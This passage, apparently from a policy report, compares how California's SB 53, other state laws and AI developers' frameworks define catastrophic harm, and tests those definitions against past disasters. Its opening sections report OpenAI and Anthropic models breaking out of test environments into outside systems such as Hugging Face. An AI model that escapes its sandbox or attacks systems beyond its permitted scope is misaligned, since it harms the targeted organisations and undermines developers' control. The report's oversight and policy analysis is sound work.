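Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incidents had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. He did not answer directly, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

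OpenAI therefore probably filed no formal report, though such reports are confidential and the public would not necessarily know if it had.

Snow did not explain which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan had just complained that SB 53 left "gaping holes", saying loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. That overstates the bar, since one actual injury would be enough. When she listed the thresholds to Snow, she mentioned computing power, money, casualties and damage. Neither of them mentioned deception, the one category that might have applied, in this exchange, and the background paper's summary of the reporting duty also omits it. The state may have analysed that category privately, but its public explanation does not address it.

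The Office of Emergency Services did not publicly change its position after METR's report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson was right, but did not explain why this incident, among the first of its kind, should be exempt. At the hearing, Snow had been more open to change, saying his office was still evaluating the thresholds. After the incidents, the office had also briefed developers on their reporting duties.

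Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. Among other events, the bill would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the state would not have needed to prove deception or show that anyone was injured.

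A mandatory report might not have revealed much. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure revealed much more, but on the company's terms. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

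Bonta later opened an investigation into the break-in. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he said he was watching whether AI companies complied with laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 is not on that list, though he could still use it. OpenAI's binding agreement with Bonta, from its 2025 restructuring, also requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. He could investigate a breach of that agreement without finding more than 50 casualties.

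Other states also acted without waiting for harm on that scale. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), officials accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

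### Anthropic's disclosed breaches

Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53's categories less well than OpenAI's do. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. In three cases, an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the organisations Claude broke into had names similar to those in the test. Guru said the models believed they were still in the exercise.

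If that account is right, Claude didn't escape from anything, and Anthropic probably didn't lose control of it in SB 53's sense. The models attacked the wrong targets because people had set up the test badly. Guru also said that Claude had realised it was online, which makes it harder to understand why it believed everything was still an exercise. But a model can notice an open connection and use it without deceiving anyone.

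There was a further obstacle to reporting in at least one case, because SB 53's incident categories cover only frontier models and Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report a critical safety incident. Guru asked whether the amount of training that brings a model under the act is still the right threshold.

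Anthropic announced the breaches nine days after OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search. That would have been within SB 53's 15-day deadline if the duty to report had applied, although a public announcement does not replace a report to the state.

### Which text moved each decision

OpenAI's public reasons for restricting Astra all come from the Preparedness Framework. Within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was pausing any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Astra work was still on hold on 18 August while the company moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI acted quickly, before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, which suggests that the level itself influenced the decision somewhat.

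OpenAI may also have had other reasons for the decision. The coalition's letter had arrived three days earlier, and the company had good reason to look careful after the break-in. No public document shows that this pressure affected the decision, but a company would be unlikely to disclose that. The dispute over the unreleased July model also shows how much depends on who applies the label. The critics thought the model had met the definition of Critical, but only OpenAI could decide whether to classify it that way.

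OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown in August to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The incident did not have to reach any threshold of harm to change what OpenAI did. The company stopped some training because its models had behaved in a way that its controls failed to prevent.

In May, OpenAI decided to write a separate legal document, citing new legal requirements. Those requirements are enough to explain the decision, and Anthropic had already separated its documents before anyone filed the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The complaint had shown that a loosely worded promise in the Preparedness Framework could expose OpenAI to penalties, and the new document reduced that exposure. The complaint may therefore also have influenced the decision, though this is an inference.

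SB 53's thresholds had a documented effect on only one decision, Snow's conclusion that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. Developers would have to watch for this conduct whether or not it hurt anyone. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary.

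## How far apart the definitions are, and whether they are converging

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its severity threshold at least 40 times as high as California's SB 53 for casualties and at least 200 times as high for monetary damage. The other large developers' voluntary frameworks give no figures, so nobody outside those companies can say how far their definitions are from the statutory ones. Three states have adopted the same definition. Several companies have copied its figures into documents written to comply with the law, but none has put them in a voluntary framework.

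### The definitions side by side

The table lists the definitions as they stood at the start of December 2026. California, New York and Illinois share a row because the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The figures for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework come from quotations in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

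| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | The model's part | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | Materially contributes, through one of three kinds of conduct | Foreseeable and material risk |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | No | Risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
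| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damages or losses | Yes | Materially contributes | Foreseeable and material risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No | Makes possible an outcome that is out of reach without frontier AI | Plausible causal path |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in financial damages | Presumably as in SB 53 | Presumably as in SB 53 | Presumably as in SB 53 |
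| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "The most severe potential harms", such as existential threats | No figure | No | Differs between capability thresholds | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Severe", undefined | No figure | No | Adds harm compared with a world without generative AI | Heightened risk, along a foreseeable path |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | "Large scale, devastating" harm to humanity | "Significant financial loss", for cyberattacks and fraud | No | Substantially contributes | Could plausibly happen |
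| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | "Severe or systemic harm", undefined | No figure | No | None stated | Estimated for each risk, with no level given |

No row in the table gives a probability. The definitions are closest on how much the model must contribute to the harm. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a "material factor", which is nearly the same as California's test.

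A definition with a higher dollar figure can cover harms that one with a lower figure excludes. Millions of small AI-assisted frauds that cost their victims $300 billion in a year would exceed the figure in OpenAI's voluntary framework, but SB 53 would exclude them because it requires the harm to come from a single incident.

### The ratios and what they imply

No developer or legislature has published the ratios that follow. They come from dividing the figures in one document by those in another.

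"Thousands of people" means at least 2,000, which is 40 times SB 53's figure of 50. "Hundreds of billions of dollars" means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times SB 53's $1 billion. At the top of these ranges, 9,000 people would be 180 times SB 53's figure and $900 billion would be 900 times.

On the lowest reading of OpenAI's thresholds, a chemical attack that just met California's casualty threshold would have to cause 40 times as many casualties to meet OpenAI's. A cyberattack that destroyed only property and just met California's damage threshold would have to cause 200 times as much damage, so the gap is five times as wide for money as for people. The difference therefore matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

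Each pair of figures also implies a dollar value per casualty. SB 53's is $20 million, and OpenAI's is $100 million if both of its figures are read at their lowest. The US Department of Transportation uses $13 million per death prevented, so SB 53's value is about one and a half times as high and OpenAI's nearly eight times. But OpenAI's value varies widely with how its figures are read. It falls to $22 million, close to SB 53's, with 9,000 people and $200 billion, and rises to $450 million with 2,000 people and $900 billion.

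California's rate looks less ordinary when injuries are included. The department values a serious injury, in its classification, at roughly a tenth of a death, or $1.4 million. At that value, 51 serious injuries come to about $70 million, far below the law's $1 billion dollar threshold. A legislature may well want to give people much more weight than property, but nothing in the published record suggests that California's legislators, or OpenAI, worked out a rate before choosing their round numbers.

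### Four past events

Past disasters test the definitions better than imaginary ones because their tolls are known. The next table is based on the assumptions that a frontier model materially contributed to each event and that COVID-19 began with a deliberate release, which nobody has established.

| Event | Approximate toll | SB 53's figures | SB 53's list of conduct | OpenAI's legal figures | OpenAI's voluntary figures |
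|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 dead, 54 critically or severely hurt | Met, because injuries count | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help with the sarin | Not met | Not met |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No known deaths, $10 billion in losses | Unclear: depends on the value of the wiped data | Only if the model attacked without human supervision | Probably met, if "losses" includes lost business | Not met |
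| 11 September 2001 | 2,977 dead, $22 billion in property damage and clean-up in New York | Met | No, because people directed the attacks | Met | Met for deaths, not for money |
| COVID-19 | At least 7 million dead, trillions of dollars in lost output | Met for deaths, doubtful for property | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon | Met | Met |

In Tokyo, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five underground trains. A widely cited hospital count lists 17 patients in critical condition, 37 in severe condition and 984 with moderate symptoms. Some of the 14 people who died were presumably among the critical patients, so between 54 and 68 people were killed or seriously hurt. The attack may therefore have passed California's threshold of 51 by only three people.

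The margin depends on what counts as a "serious" injury, which SB 53 doesn't define. California's workplace safety law treats an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests. Hospitals admitted hundreds of people after the Tokyo attack, so it would easily meet SB 53's threshold under that definition. The attack's 14 deaths are far below the 50 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and it would not meet the company's voluntary threshold even if all 984 moderate cases counted as grave injuries.

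A developer could also argue that the releases on the five trains were five separate incidents. It would probably lose, since one group carried out a single plan within minutes. If it won, the hospital count for each train would probably be below 51.

The US and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, an attack that spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers around the world. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, a twentieth of OpenAI's voluntary threshold. The estimate comes from the White House, and Tom Bossert, a former official there, confirmed it to Wired.

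Most of the $10 billion would not count under SB 53 because it was lost business and recovery costs. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, but reinstalling a machine is much cheaper than replacing it. The statute does cover intangible property, so the amount that counts would depend on how much a court thought the wiped data was worth.

That question might never arise. If officers had used a model to write the code and then released it themselves, SB 53's list would not cover the attack, however much the damage cost, because people would have supervised it.

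The death toll of the 11 September attacks was almost 60 times the figure in California's SB 53. But if a model had helped the hijackers plan the attacks, that would not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the hijackers used no weapon on the law's list and directed the attacks themselves.

OpenAI's voluntary framework would also exclude the attacks, for a different reason. The death toll meets its threshold of "thousands", but OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also requires an outcome to be "net new", and the hijackers did not use AI. Even a much lower or higher severity threshold would not change either result.

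The financial losses were closer to California's figures than to OpenAI's. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated property damage and clean-up in the city at $21.6 billion, and the city's total losses through June 2002 at $33 billion to $36 billion. Even $36 billion is less than a fifth of $200 billion, though it excludes losses elsewhere in the country.

The attacks also led to the best-known dispute about what counts as one event. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that two planes hitting two towers were two "occurrences" under his insurance, which would have doubled the maximum payment. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for some insurers and another jury found two for others, because the contracts differed. No such contract defines SB 53's phrase "a single incident". Whether an attack this deadly was one incident or two would not matter, since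 the toll at each tower was far above 50.

The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021 alone. The International Monetary Fund estimated lost output at about $13.8 trillion through 2024. Almost none of that loss was property damage, so a pandemic could cost trillions and still not meet SB 53's dollar threshold. The deaths alone would be enough to meet the law's definition if a court treated one release and everything that followed as a single incident.

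SB 53 would probably not cover the same pandemic if it began with an accident in a laboratory where a model had helped with vaccine research, because nobody would have been making a weapon. OpenAI's legal document covers accidents as well as attacks.

COVID-19 is the only one of the four events that clearly reaches the scale of harm in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which uses it as the benchmark for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's framework provides no way to tell where any of the four would fall.

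### xAI: from 100 deaths to no figure

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It is the only developer known to have chosen a figure of its own close to the law's. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, xAI said it would focus on risks of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It kept both figures in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that August. The implied rate was $10 million per death, the nearest of any to the Department of Transportation's.

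Two days before SB 53 came into force, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced those figures with the statutory definition, quoted without its exceptions. The risks it covered included, but were not limited to, catastrophic risk under the statute. The framework also set two numerical conditions for releasing a model, neither of which depends on whether the casualty threshold for a catastrophe is 50 or 100. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

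The latest version appears to be xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June. It contains no casualty or dollar figure, doesn't name California's act, and drops the two release conditions. xAI now uses the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice, promises to go ahead with a model only if its "systemic risks" are acceptable, and adds harmful manipulation to its list of risks.

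Two sentences on residual risk in xAI's June version are identical to sentences in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier. One refers to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which OpenAI's document sets out but xAI's does not. xAI probably copied the sentences, though both companies could have used the same template. Either way, treating shared wording as convergence would overstate how much the two companies agree.

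The statutory definition still applies to xAI, regardless of what its framework leaves out. But an employee or outside assessor can no longer tell from the current framework that an attack likely to injure 60 people is in scope.

### Meta: devastating harm, and theft from a company

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has been in its second version since 7 April 2026, and Meta applied it to a later release in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects on humanity. This wording is close to Anthropic's and sounds far more severe than 51 casualties.

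The specific outcomes Meta lists are much milder, and they include many harms that the general definition seems to leave out. One is a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta's example is an intruder who holds a company to ransom or steals its most valuable intellectual property. NotPetya would clearly qualify. Another is large-scale fraud, including romance and investment scams, which SB 53's single-incident rule would mostly exclude. For biology and chemistry, the first outcome listed is the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

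Meta provisionally rates a model high risk if it can solve at least 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta does not release such a model in that form until harder tests are complete. An illustrative condition for release is that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of the requests in a test on biological weapons. Meta does not explain how it derived either percentage from "devastating".

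The April revision also made one part of Meta's framework stricter and another looser. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat, which is an easier threshold to meet than the earlier "uniquely enable". But the prescribed response when a model reaches the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta also borrowed from California's SB 53. Its definition of a frontier model includes the act's threshold of 10^26 operations, and its whistleblower plans repeat the act's phrase about a "specific and substantial danger". Meta did not adopt the act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It writes in its glossary that industry and regulators lack consensus on some of these terms, and that it may update them as consensus grows.

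### Four readings of the trend

The state laws have clearly converged, in both wording and figures. The usual casualty threshold was once 100, as in SB 53's July 2025 draft, New York's RAISE Act as first passed and xAI's framework. In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the liability bill that OpenAI backed, used 100 or more, and another bill used more than 100. California then lowered its threshold to 50, and New York, Illinois's enacted law and two federal proposals adopted the new figure.

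Morrison Foerster reports that New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These changes show that legislators want matching laws, but they are weak evidence that 50 is the right figure, because the later texts copied California's and California never explained its choice.

Courts in New York and California could still interpret "serious injury" differently. New York's car insurance law counts any fracture as a serious injury, whereas California's workplace law defines the term mainly by hospital stays. If judges in each state adopted their own state's meaning, an incident that broke 60 people's wrists could count as a catastrophe in New York but not in California.

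The companies have adopted the legal figures only in documents written for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic each put them in a compliance framework, and xAI used them for six months in a document it wrote for SB 53. Google DeepMind and Meta, which seem to have one framework each, leave them out. Meta's revision copies California's figure for computing power, which suggests that the company chose to leave out the severity figures in particular. A likely reason is that a compute threshold only determines which models are in scope, whereas an Attorney General could cite a casualty figure against a framework that ignored a 60-casualty scenario.

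Voluntary definitions of severe harm are shifting from figures to words more consistently than they are moving higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published severity figures of their own choosing, but only OpenAI's remain, in a framework it is now rewriting. Only Anthropic's definition has clearly moved higher, from thousands of deaths to existential threats. OpenAI's has stayed at the same level since 2025, and xAI's was never high.

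Companies that define severe harm differently have capability thresholds that look similar, at least for biological weapons. In the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets side by side, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower threshold both concern help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Microsoft's High level includes helping someone with a science or engineering education make a known weapon. Magic, a small developer of coding models, refers to a "non-expert". Most of these companies also have a separate or higher test for helping experts create something new. Their definitions of severe harm range from thousands of casualties to no definition at all.

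The similarity of the companies' thresholds is the best evidence that the severity figure has little effect on them. It isn't conclusive, because the companies also read one another's documents. In the Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The thresholds could therefore be similar because of imitation, even if a company working independently from a figure of 50 casualties would have chosen a different one.

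The resemblance is also much weaker for cyberattacks. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's describes technical feats, and Meta's starts from financial loss. The dollar figures are furthest apart in this field, so this is where an agreed figure would be most likely to change what a developer tests for.

### The case for one shared definition

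Developers increasingly judge their own risk against their rivals', as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on competitors' models show. Each judgement involves a claim about how much severe harm a rival's model could cause. If one company uses "severe harm" to mean 5,000 deaths and another uses it to mean 200, neither they nor the public can tell whether their claims agree.

A common definition would also help the auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028. An auditor reviewing two companies could ask both how they handled the same scenario, such as a nerve agent attack with 80 casualties. At present, one company could answer that the scenario is below its threshold, and another could answer that it has no threshold.

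Aviation shows that this kind of agreement is possible. Under international rules, an injury on an aircraft is serious if, for example, it leads to more than 48 hours in hospital or involves a broken bone other than in the fingers, toes or nose. Investigators in different countries can therefore count accidents the same way.

A shared definition also doesn't have to make a framework longer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU's Code and SB 53, although METR warns that it may not fully comply with either.

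If every company adopted the whole definition in California's SB 53, OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks would cover less hacking, because the law's list of conduct leaves out cyberattacks that people supervise. A sensible shared definition would use SB 53's figures, define "serious injury", and leave the list of conduct to each law.

### The case for keeping two

A reporting duty and a research programme need different thresholds. Suppose a company is worried about a chemical attack that would kill 60 people and a pandemic that would kill five million. Each year, the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and the pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected deaths are 0.6 a year from the attack and 500 a year from the pandemic. A threshold of 50 deaths covers both events without showing that the pandemic deserves far more attention, while a threshold in the thousands covers only the pandemic.

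Aviation also supports this side, because it uses different thresholds for investigating accidents and certifying aircraft, and nobody thinks the two should match. An event counts as an accident that must be investigated if it causes even one serious injury. Engineers certifying a new airliner focus on "catastrophic" failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft. Under American guidance, the acceptable rate for these is about one in a billion flight hours.

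But the engineers' definition comes with a probability, and regulators publish and enforce both standards. OpenAI's higher definition has no probability, and only OpenAI enforces it. Its lower definition is enforceable in California, but the tiers beneath it are largely the ones OpenAI had already written for the higher definition.

Keeping two definitions is reasonable if a developer also shows that its tests would catch harms between the two figures. For OpenAI, those are attacks with between 51 and about 2,000 casualties. For a handful of such attacks, the company could publish the capability level a model would need to make each one possible. The first could be a repeat of the Tokyo attack, carried out by three amateurs instead of a well-funded cult.
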